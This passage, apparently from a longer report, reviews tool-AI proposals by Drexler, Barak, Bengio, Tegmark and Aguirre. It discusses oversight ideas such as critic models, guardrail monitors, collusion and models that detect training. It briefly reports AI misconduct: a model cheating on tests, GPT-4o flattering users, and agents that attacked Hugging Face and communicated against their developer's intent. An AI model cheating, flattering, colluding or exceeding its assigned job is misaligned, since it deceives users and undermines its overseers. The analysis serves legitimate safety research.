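Karnofsky's tool was a single program that showed its plan to a person, but Drexler allowed services to act without approval at each step. For example, he counted a self-driving car's planning and steering as services, although the car doesn't ask its passenger to approve each turn. He also expected developers to build agents for particular tasks. In his separability claim, Karnofsky put the safeguard between calculation and execution, whereas Drexler relied mainly on limits to the task, such as its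 duration, the resources it may use and the side effects that count against it.

The broom in Soares's cauldron example shows how such limits could work. Another bucket gains it 0.0005 points, so a penalty of 0.001 points per bucket would stop the endless fetching. Mickey would still have to think of every side effect that matters and set a penalty for each.

Drexler's approach also gives him a better answer than Karnofsky had to the competition claim. He accepted that people would hand over decisions that need speed. But he thought quality mattered more than speed in strategic decisions, and that a system able to make an excellent decision could just as well suggest it to a person. The argument is convincing for a decision that a company makes once a year, since a week of human thought adds only about 2% to the time. It is less convincing for the many small choices in between, because a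 coding agent may make hundreds of them in an afternoon, and together they can determine what the company ends up with.

The report also addresses the worry that an AI adviser would manipulate its clients. Drexler proposed scoring advice by what would happen if the client followed it, without rewarding the adviser for persuading the client to do so. For example, using invented numbers, a patient might have a choice between a treatment worth 10, which he has a 30% chance of accepting, and one worth 6, which he has a 90% chance of accepting. An adviser trained on what actually happens would score 3 on average for recommending the first and 5.4 for the second. It could raise its average to 9.5 by frightening the patient until he was 95% likely to accept the first. Under Drexler's scoring, the treatments count as 10 and 6 however likely the patient is to accept them, so the adviser gains nothing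 by frightening him.

That removes one reason for an adviser to mislead people, although its makers must now estimate the results of advice that nobody took. Even so, Drexler warned that competition might favour systems with "perversely appealing messages". In 2023 he thought this had not happened yet, but it soon did in a mild form. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had begun to flatter users, and partly blamed a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

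### His own review in July 2023

On 10 July 2023, Drexler reviewed his report section by section, using summaries drafted with help from GPT-4. In *“Reframing Superintelligence” + LLMs + 4 years* (Drexler, 2023), he wrote that his abstract model fitted reality "quite well", although the technology had "diverged far from anything I'd anticipated".

Drexler thought language models had strengthened his distinction between learning and competence. He had argued in his report that a system can use its abilities without continuing to learn. Language models showed that a system can also learn a great deal without first having to act. This counts against Gwern's claim that agents would be more intelligent. Drexler found it somewhat reassuring, because he thought a little reinforcement learning on particular tasks was less hazardous than acquiring general knowledge by acting in the world. It is less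 reassuring now, because developers have since greatly increased their use of reinforcement learning.

His clearest success was the report's forecast that machine learning could use books, news, law and advice columns to predict what people would approve of, and that other AI systems could consult those predictions. "This has happened", Drexler wrote in 2023. An AI that was at least trying to serve people could check its plan and find that forced brain surgery was not an acceptable way to make them happy. He added that most AI nightmares involve felonies, so consulting the law would help too. This argument depends heavily on the AI trying to serve people. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated even though it could presumably have predicted that its testers would disapprove.

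Other updates weakened his earlier position. He had argued that a single general agent would be more complicated to build than a set of services. He conceded that language models had undercut this argument "significantly (but not decisively)", because one system now had such a broad range of abilities. He also took them as evidence that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought. He called their ability to imitate people "far from reassuring", since a model that can play any human character can play a dangerous one, even if a rational machine would have no reason to behave that way.

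### One model in place of many

Three weeks before Drexler's review, Matthew Barnett published a more critical one, *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (2023). He still agreed with much of the report but thought it had neglected foundation models, large models that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many uses. The report had given him the impression, perhaps against Drexler's intention, that people would train a new model from scratch for each task in the economy. A commenter on Barnett's post went further, writing that GPT-4 was more unified than Drexler's writing would have led anyone to expect and that Yudkowsky's picture from 2017 looked more prophetic.

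Barnett's reading was fair. The 2019 report describes research done with "diverse, specialized AI tools" and argues that specialisation has robust advantages in learning different skills. Drexler also admitted that he "had envisioned specialized systems providing specialized services".

Drexler answered that general ability makes it easier to specialise. With some further training or only a suitable prompt, a company can turn one broad model into a translator, a medical adviser or a programmer, each of which still does a limited job. The basis for this defence was already in the report, which advised readers to concentrate on services and treat their implementation as a separate question.

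The defence saves Drexler's model by making it compatible with nearly any technology. If a service can run on either a narrow program or the most general system ever built, the spread of services is little evidence of which kind of AI people will build. The defence also weakens the report's safety case, which relied partly on restricting what a system knows and can do. A translator trained only to translate could not break into a bank's computers even if something went badly wrong, but a general model working as a translator may well know how, and only its instructions, its training and its lack of access to other software prevent it from doing so.

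### Building a factory with an open agency

In *The Open Agency Model* (February 2023), Drexler set out a version of his proposal that assumed large general models. He divided a big task, such as building a factory, into roles and gave each role to a different system or person.

Suppose a company wants to build a battery factory within three years on a fixed budget. It gives these requirements to several generative models, which write many plans. Other models then criticise the plans. One might check the costs, another the flood risk, and another whether the suppliers can deliver. The company's managers read the best few plans along with the criticisms and choose one. Separate systems then carry out the steps, each with its own deadline and budget, so the system that orders steel does not decide where the factory goes. Further systems compare the results with the plan, and the managers revise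 it as they learn more.

The company discards most of the plans, and no AI system needs to have the factory as its goal. An ordinary language model agent would instead make the plan, carry it out and report on the result. Drexler thought that combining these steps in one opaque process would have drawbacks and would not really make things simpler. He described agents built from language models as "opaque, unitary, and perhaps not the best point of departure for developing safe AI". He accepted single agents for quick, narrow jobs such as driving. He also noted that people already divided small tasks between themselves and AI, for example when a program proposes several trips, the traveller picks one and the program books it.

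The following month, in *Role Architectures* (Drexler, 2023), he explained why he expected this to make alignment easier. It seems very hard to ensure that a public chatbot behaves well whatever anyone types. A model that only checks steel prices gets a known kind of input and can do very few things, so its makers have much less to get right.

Readers raised several objections. One reader calculated how little the managers contribute by choosing a plan. Picking one plan out of *N* conveys at most log₂ *N* bits of information about what they want. A choice among four billion plans conveys at most 32 bits, or four bytes, while a serious plan runs to thousands of bytes. The models that write the plans therefore determine almost everything in them. The reader suggested asking people to compare pairs of plans repeatedly, because each comparison can provide up to one more bit. The calculation is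 a good reason not to credit the managers with writing the plan. It matters less for safety, since one bit is enough to reject a plan, provided that somebody can tell it is dangerous.

Another reader thought the people in the process would make it too slow to defend anyone against a hostile AI. A defender replied that models could do most of the checking automatically, using perhaps 10 to 20 times as much computation as a single model, and that companies liable for mistakes would pay for it. Automatic checking would make the process faster but remove some of the human choice that made the proposal attractive. A third reader observed that corporations full of decent people can still pursue bad ends and are notoriously hard to change, so a system made of harmless parts may still be harmful. This reader also thought Drexler had compared his design with a straw man, because developers can set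 time limits and budgets for a single agent too.

The proposal depends heavily on the critics not conspiring with the planners. Drexler argued that people could easily prevent collusion by using models with different training and roles, having them compete, and giving them no memory of earlier rounds. He noted that Yudkowsky rejected this argument. Drexler also said that the same large model could fill every role, so a critic may be a copy of the planner with a different prompt. In 2023 he described communication between models as "strictly optional". But the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 communicated although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. OpenAI had not set those agents to check one another's work, so the incident did not test Drexler's design, but it shows that keeping models apart takes considerable engineering, which his argument had made sound easy.

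The idea has had some practical influence. The researcher known as davidad wrote the Safeguarded AI programme for ARIA, a British government research funding agency. In a 2024 note to *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, he wrote that he still considered the programme an open agency architecture.

### Possible, though not inevitable

Drexler's position allows that people may build dangerous agents. In his 2023 review, he wrote that under his model such agents "could emerge with relative ease, and perhaps unavoidably". He described his proposal as an addition to the old concern about agents and said he took the importance of that concern for granted. His 2019 report had already listed dangerous agents among the things that advanced services could help people build. Its preface called agency "optional", which is a much weaker claim than Karnofsky's that tools are the default.

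The concession is therefore mostly a restatement, though Drexler did change his estimate of what people would do. He had argued in the report that general agents would offer "no compelling value" to anyone who already had comprehensive services. In 2023 he still knew of no persuasive argument that such agents would be more valuable or safer, but he now thought that people would probably develop them, partly out of habit and for "bragging rights". One reader offered a plainer explanation, that someone who wants more money has an obvious use for an agent that will earn it by any means with almost no supervision.

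Drexler had also suggested that superintelligent services would, or readily could, come before superintelligent agents, and that people could use the services to build defences that would make the agents less dangerous. Language models make this order harder to rely on. Once a general model is good enough to plan those defences, somebody can presumably turn it into an agent the same week by running it in a loop with other software. People will have to create any gap between the services and the agents by controlling who can use the model and for what.

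### Barak's forklift

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, made a related argument in May 2023. *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (Barak, 2023) compares intelligence to physical strength. The strongwoman Olga Liashchuk can carry a 300-kilogram yoke. Barak can't, but he and a forklift together would be stronger than she is. He concluded that strength is best seen as a property of a whole system, and that a forklift can add strength to whatever its driver is doing. A model like GPT-4 could similarly add intelligence to the work of a person or an AI agent without being an agent itself.

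One commenter agreed that training a model on prediction gives it mostly intelligence and little agency, but wrote that the result can "very easily be turned into an agent", citing AutoGPT, and that competition pushes people to do this. Another wrote that an intelligent system without agency could certainly exist, but only "temporarily".

Barak thought that prediction accounted for nearly all of an agent's intelligence, because developers train a model in trillions of small steps and could not do that if the model had to act in the world and wait for the result each time. In an agent that trades stocks with GPT-4, he put the underlying model's share of the computing at 99.9%, with a small amount of further training and prompting added. He did not dispute that people would build agents or that agents would be useful, and he said he was not arguing for the position that Gwern had attacked.

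That figure no longer holds for some models. When xAI presented Grok 4 in July 2025, its charts showed reinforcement learning using about as much computing power as the original training. Even where the share is still small, a brief period of reinforcement learning could give a very knowledgeable model a persistent aim. Barak's account explains well why GPT-3 could be so capable and so passive, but it gives less reason to expect the systems that people build from such models to stay passive.

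Barak himself drew a different conclusion from it. He thought that if many agents could borrow the same intelligence, a world of competing agents was more likely than one dominated by a single agent, but he said that such a world might not be any safer.

### Agents as more services

Drexler has since treated language model agents as a further sign that he was right about structure. In June 2025, in *Orchestrating Intelligence* (Drexler, 2025), he wrote that "agentic" systems, in which some models direct other, specialised ones, were spreading, and that even being a generalist was becoming a specialised role. This is partly accurate, since a coding agent may hand a search or a test to a helper and wait for the answer. But the helper is often the same general model with narrower instructions, so the arrangement is closer to the roles he described in 2023 than to the separate systems he imagined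 in 2019.

Drexler also continued to look for safety in the arrangement of AI systems rather than in the character of any one model. On his website, *AI Prospects*, he summed up his January 2025 essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* in a line that asked how people can trust entities smarter than themselves and answered that they don't have to. This goes well beyond Karnofsky's 2012 position that people could trust a tool because it had no motive to deceive them.

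Drexler still has influential admirers. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 441*, credited him with seeing before ChatGPT that people's first contact with truly powerful AI would be with a collection of improving services, and not with one inscrutable agent. Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, and his description fits the early chatbots and translation programs well. The title of that issue of his newsletter, though, is *My agents are working. Are yours?*

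Drexler can count those agents as services as long as each does a limited job and stops. The agents that attacked Hugging Face six months later also had limited jobs but went beyond them.

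## Bengio and Tegmark: tool AI as a choice that must be enforced

Drexler treated agents as optional but thought people would probably build them. Yoshua Bengio, Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre want to prevent that. They agree with Karnofsky's 2012 essay that powerful AI should be something like a tool, but not that it will be one by default. So they have to explain what would stop people from building agents, a problem Karnofsky had mostly treated as a matter of security against reckless builders.

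### A scientist who does no experiments

Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal, shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks. In his essay *AI Scientists*, published on 7 May 2023, he proposed modeling AI on a theoretical physicist who reads everything and never runs an experiment. He argued that such a system could be very useful without acting in the world, so nobody would first have to solve the problem of giving an AI the right goals.

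Bengio described two neural networks. The first, the "AI Scientist", would read data and propose theories to explain it, perhaps in the form of scientific papers. It would have no goals, make no plans and answer no questions. The second would learn from the AI Scientist how to answer questions. He called it the "AI Agent" because a user could ask it how to achieve something, or feed it sensor readings and let it choose one action after another.

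Karnofsky would have called the second network a tool, as long as a person decided what to do with its answers. Bengio was stricter, which makes sense given Tallinn's old point that a short program can turn an adviser into an agent. But Bengio's safest system was also less useful, since most people with a problem want an answer rather than a collection of theories. By 2025 he had moved question answering into the system he described as non-agentic.

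The essay also suggested a ban on powerful autonomous AI unless its makers could prove it safe. Bengio didn't think safety guidelines would be enough, because unsafe systems might help their owners on the battlefield or in the market. He called this a mainly political and legal challenge, and wondered whether the current world order could meet it.

One reader on LessWrong thought the proposal was very similar to earlier ones for tool AI, and recommended Gwern's essay as the best response. Another replied that people could use tool AI to work out how to make agents safe, so a ban would only have to last until they succeeded. This repeats Karnofsky's claim about the usefulness of tool AI. It makes a ban easier to imagine, though nobody knows how many years the ban would have to last.

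### Theories and probabilities

In February 2025, Bengio, Cohen and eleven colleagues turned the idea into a research plan in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They divide agency into intelligence, goals and "affordances", meaning what a system can do. A person with locked-in syndrome, for example, may be highly intelligent but has no affordances. They claim that an AI needs all three to pose the dangers that worry them most. Their proposed system, Scientist AI, would be intelligent but have no goals, and it could only output probabilities.

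It has two parts. A world model proposes theories and gives each a weight, which depends on how simple the theory is and how well it fits the data:

weight of a theory ∝ 2^(−its length in bits) × probability of the data if the theory is true

An inference machine then answers questions by averaging over the theories:

probability of an answer = the sum, over all theories, of (weight of the theory × probability of the answer if that theory is true)

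Suppose a doctor asks whether a new combination of drugs will harm a patient, and two theories fit the evidence equally well. The chance of harm is zero under the first theory and 20% under the second. The weights add up to 1, so each theory gets a weight of one half, and the inference machine should output 10%. A network trained in the usual way might use only the first theory and output zero, because ordinary training does not penalise it for ignoring the second.

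Nobody can list every theory, so the inference machine would be a neural network that approximates the sum. Bengio and colleagues expect the approximation to improve with more computing power, and hope this would make the system safer as it grows. They acknowledge that researchers had so far tested the methods for generating theories only in narrow subjects, and only on theories short enough for a fairly small network to generate.

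The plan also responds to Gwern's claim that programs learn better when they can act. Scientist AI could recommend the experiment that would best distinguish its theories, and people could carry it out. This would give the system some of the benefit of choosing its own data. If two theories are equally likely, an experiment provides no information about which is right when both predict the same result, and one bit, enough to settle the question, when they predict opposite results. Relying on a person to run the experiment hardly matters in a drug trial that lasts a year, but it would seriously slow software research, where a test may take a second.

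### Why ordinary language models do not qualify

Bengio and his colleagues don't think today's chatbots are Scientist AI, even though a chatbot also answers questions and leaves the action to its user. They accept that a base model trained only on human text is not goal-directed, but they point out that people with goals wrote the text. A prompt can bring out a persona that lies or tries to preserve itself, much as janus had described, and developers can't anticipate every prompt.

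Like janus, they point out that a language model predicts what people write rather than what is true. Instructing it to make only true statements doesn't fix this, because the training text includes people who promise to tell the truth but then lie or make mistakes.

In 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit that develops Scientist AI. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* argues that training an assistant model to please people teaches it to "care" about the effects of its own answers. LawZero blames this for flattery and, more generally, for goals that nobody intended.

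Scientist AI would learn from the same text after another program had labelled it. LawZero's *The Scientist AI* gives the example of replacing "Newton has an apple" with a record that Newton said so in 1666. Whether he had an apple becomes a separate question, and one possible explanation for his statement is that he did. Only direct measurements, proofs and the results of computer programs would go in as facts.

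Outside science, nearly everything people write would be a claim, so the system would seldom see a confirmed fact about, say, a politician's motives. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) reply that the system must always consider that somebody may have made a claim because it is true. They expect the truth to be a compact explanation when many sources agree. That is plausible for the boiling point of water, but many sources also agree when a mistake is popular. Bengio and his colleagues describe this part of their case as an assumption that still needs testing.

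### A program that checks agents

Bengio and his colleagues accepted in 2025 that companies might build powerful agents whatever the risks, so they also proposed using Scientist AI as a guardrail. When an agent proposes an action, Scientist AI estimates the probability of harm, and other software blocks the action if that probability is above a limit set by people. If a safety rule is ambiguous, Scientist AI considers several readings of it and can flag the action if it would break any plausible one.

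An agent with a guardrail is still an agent, because no person decides on each action. This makes the guardrail easier to sell than tool AI, since an automatic check might take only a second or two.

The guardrail could still block many harmless actions. Suppose an agent takes a million actions, of which 100 are harmful, and the guardrail catches 99% of the harmful ones but also blocks 1% of the harmless ones. It stops 99 harmful actions and about 10,000 harmless ones. About 99 out of every 100 alarms are then false, which gives the company a strong incentive to raise the limit or switch the guardrail off. A guardrail that blocks any action that breaks a rule under some plausible reading will probably raise more false alarms.

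Bengio and colleagues also say that the guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks. If Gwern is right that agents become more intelligent than tools, a guardrail without agency will eventually be less capable than the agents it checks. Nobody has yet built a Scientist AI large enough to settle this.

LawZero's first practical aim is the guardrail. According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, LawZero wants to build one that companies can attach to existing models. The 2025 plan was to adapt an ordinary language model for this job, despite the faults of such models described in the same plan, and later replace it with a system trained from scratch. When LawZero launched, BGR pointed out that the guardrail would help only if companies such as OpenAI and Google agreed to use it.

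### Whether a predictor could hide a planner

Bostrom claimed that a very powerful tool may contain hidden planning, a search that behaves like an agent. Bengio answers that the right training will not produce such a search. Scientist AI would learn from a fixed set of data, and training would change only the numbers inside the network, so the network could never do better by changing the world. It would keep no memory between questions.

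Predictions can still affect what they predict. If people trust a forecast about an election, it may change how they vote, and several different forecasts could each come true once published. A program that could choose among them would have some power over the result. Bengio and his colleagues suggest asking the program instead what would happen if nobody saw the forecast. That answer is safer, but less useful to someone who has to plan for what happens after people see it.

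They also argue that the preference for short theories works against hidden agendas. A theory that needs ten extra bits to describe an agent's secret instructions has its weight divided by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. But this penalty applies to the theories the system considers, while Bostrom was worried about the search that finds them. A neural network would do that search, and nobody would have written its steps.

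Another argument is that planning a takeover would use computing power that the network needs for accurate predictions. This is convincing if planning doesn't help with prediction, but less so if the network predicts scheming people partly by working out schemes. Soares had suspected something similar of a model trained to imitate Alice.

### The 2026 safety case

Bengio's 2026 paper with Richardson and others tries to show mathematically that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. It starts by sorting all possible predictors by their training loss, a measure of how far their answers are from the ideal ones. In each narrow band of loss, some fraction of randomly initialised networks would be dangerous. Let *R* be the largest of these fractions. Training does not pick networks at random, so let *C* be the largest factor by which it can increase the fraction in any band. Then

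chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were a thousand, the chance would be at most one in a million. The proof takes only a few lines because it assumes a limit on *C*, and the hard part is showing that *R* and *C* are both small.

For *R*, Bengio and colleagues argue that a major disaster would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 dangerous moments with each of 100 users for a disaster to occur. If 1% of predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that make all 10,000 is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

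They say that the figures are only illustrative and that their theorem does not assume independence. But the number in their example is tiny almost entirely because the example does assume independence. A single network makes all 10,000 judgments, so one fault could cause every error. If one predictor in a thousand fails to recognise slow manipulation as harmful, *R* is at least one in a thousand for this disaster.

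The argument about *C* relies on what they call consequence invariance, which roughly means that training must never favour a predictor because of what its answers cause. Their example is a number that goes up or down by one at each step, where a published forecast influences the direction. To keep the number near 5, a predictor would have to push it up from below and down from above. A predictor with the symmetry they describe has to treat 3 and −3 as mirror images, so it cannot favour 5 over −5. They acknowledge that it could still push the number towards zero, which is its own mirror image.

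Real predictors will make lopsided mistakes during training, so Bengio and his colleagues require the training process to be symmetric, not every predictor it produces. They admit that this is difficult to test from outside. They also have not fully worked out how the mathematical definition relates to the informal rule against rewarding consequences.

The paper accepts a version of Bostrom's worry, that the network might contain an internal optimiser that gives coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety. It argues that this optimiser would also need a rare, coordinated pattern of errors, so *C* × *R* limits the danger from it too. Bengio's answer to the hidden-planning claim therefore depends on two numbers that he says nobody can directly compute in practice. Researchers could disprove a low estimate of *R* by finding many dangerous predictors with similar losses,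 but failing to find them would not prove that *R* is small. Bengio has proposed a test, but so far his argument has no experimental support.

The safety case is also narrow in scope. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, claims no trade-off between accuracy and safety. It adds that the case rests on assumptions and does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or larger agents built around the predictor. The paper also leaves the interaction of several predictors to future work.

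### What LawZero has built and measured

As of late 2026, LawZero does not appear to have published a test of a complete Scientist AI. Its 2026 paper lists requirements for the program that labels text but gives no finished method for meeting them. On 27 July that year, LawZero (2026) announced that Nvidia had donated computing resources, which LawZero needs to train and evaluate the main components at scale.

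In one of LawZero's experiments on ordinary language models, its researchers found that models could recognise two kinds of random disturbance to their internal signals. Dropout, which developers have used during training, switches off random parts of a network. The other kind adds random noise, which developers sometimes do when a finished model is running. LawZero discusses whether a model could use this difference to detect that it is in training. If it could, it might behave well only when its behaviour affects how developers change it. The experiment is evidence about a danger in existing models, and does not show that Scientist AI would avoid it.

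Canada and Germany have committed up to $300 million to LawZero, according to its website. Its early backers included Jaan Tallinn, who had doubted in 2011 that the first general AI would be a safe tool and stay one. His support is consistent with that doubt, since someone who expects agents by default has more reason to fund an alternative.

Bengio sees tool AI partly as a way to reach agents that people can trust. In his April 2025 talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio (2025) presented non-agentic AI as a possible first step towards safe agents. His 2025 paper suggests that humanity may need a safe superintelligent agent to defend itself against a dangerous one. LawZero says that its current research includes agentic extensions of the predictor.

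### Forbidding a combination of abilities

Tegmark and Aguirre are physicists who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk and also supported LawZero. They concentrate on which systems governments should forbid. In *The Hopium Wars*, published in October 2024, Tegmark attacked what Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called the "entente" strategy, in which democracies try to gain a clear lead over their rivals in powerful AI.

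Tegmark defines tool AI as AI that people can control and that helps them achieve particular goals. This definition is broader than Karnofsky's because it does not require a person to approve each action, so a self-driving car could count. His main concern is control, and he thinks nobody knows how to control AGI. He would let companies build any tool that met binding safety standards, much as they can sell a medicine once they have shown it is safe. AGI would be illegal until its makers could show that they could control it. He hoped the United States and China would each adopt such standards for their own protection and then press other countries to follow.

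Aguirre (2023), in *Keep the Future Human*, which he last revised in March 2025, is more specific about what to forbid. He describes AGI as the combination of high autonomy (independence of action), high generality and high intelligence. A chess program is very intelligent but narrow, a self-driving car is autonomous but does one kind of job, and a chatbot covers many subjects but acts only when prompted. Aguirre would allow all of these. On the Keep The Future Human website, he says that people must not build systems with high levels of all three properties until they can guarantee that the systems are secure.

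He proposes four measures. Governments would track the computing power that developers use for AI and cap it at 10²⁷ operations for training a model and 10²⁰ operations per second for running one. The training cap is about 50 times what outside researchers estimate OpenAI used for GPT-4. Companies would face stricter legal liability for systems that combine the three properties, and would have to meet safety standards that become more demanding as the risk increases.

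The caps are easier to enforce than a rule about autonomy, because large AI models need specialised chips that only a few companies can make. A government can count chips in a data centre, but it can't easily see whether someone is running a model in a loop. Aguirre also argues that tool AI would still be an enormous industry, with companies investing in smaller and more specialised systems.

### Whether enforcement answers the competition claim

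Gwern's claim about competition concerns what people will choose if they are free to, so a law that removes the choice is a relevant reply. But the law must restrain the companies and governments that would gain most from breaking it.

A commenter on *Annotated reply to Bengio's “AI Scientists”*, a point-by-point response to the 2023 essay, doubted that this was possible. He thought Bengio's idea was worth promoting if it could prevent accidents, but said hostile states could use open-source AI or develop their own. He believed the best protection against North Korea was for the United States to have better AI. This is close to the strategy Tegmark later criticised.

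Tegmark replies that nobody can win such a race, because the country that builds AGI first will not control it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government values winning at 100, losing control of AI at −1,000, and an agreement to hold back at 0. Racing is then worthwhile only if the government's chance of keeping control is above 1,000/1,100, or about 91%. Gwern's trading firms differed because each could profit by removing people from its decisions.

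The argument depends on governments sharing Tegmark's pessimism about control. A government that puts the chance of keeping control at 95% will still want to race, and one that expects its rival to race may see little benefit in holding back alone. Companies have another reason to continue, because they would keep much of the profit while everyone shared the risk.

Technical progress would also weaken a fixed cap. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level had been halving about every eight months. If that continued for four years, the computing power needed would halve six times, so a model at Aguirre's limit could do what would have taken 64 times as much at the start. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap, and each reduction would affect more companies.

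Autonomy is even easier to add. A general, intelligent chatbot lacks only autonomy among Aguirre's three properties, and people supplied it within weeks of GPT-4's release by running the model in a loop. A law would therefore have to limit how capable a general chatbot may be or control what every user connects it to. Bengio and his colleagues acknowledge that someone could turn their own proposed system, Scientist AI, into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and telling it the results, and that technical measures alone cannot prevent this.

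The evidence for the competition claim comes from what people have done with language models, while the case that enforcement would work rests on arguments about incentives and on precedents from other fields. Bengio mentions nuclear power and human cloning, where international agreements exist. But human cloning never offered companies large gains in output, and a reactor is much harder to copy than a computer file. No major government appears to have forbidden the combination of abilities that Aguirre describes, so his proposal hasn't been tested.

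Tegmark's plan also needs a standard that separates permitted assistants from forbidden ones. When a reader of his essay asked about a "superassistant", he agreed that reasonable standards would presumably ban an unrestricted one but allow more limited assistants that could still be very helpful. He then asked the reader which standards to propose, because many politicians would like to know.
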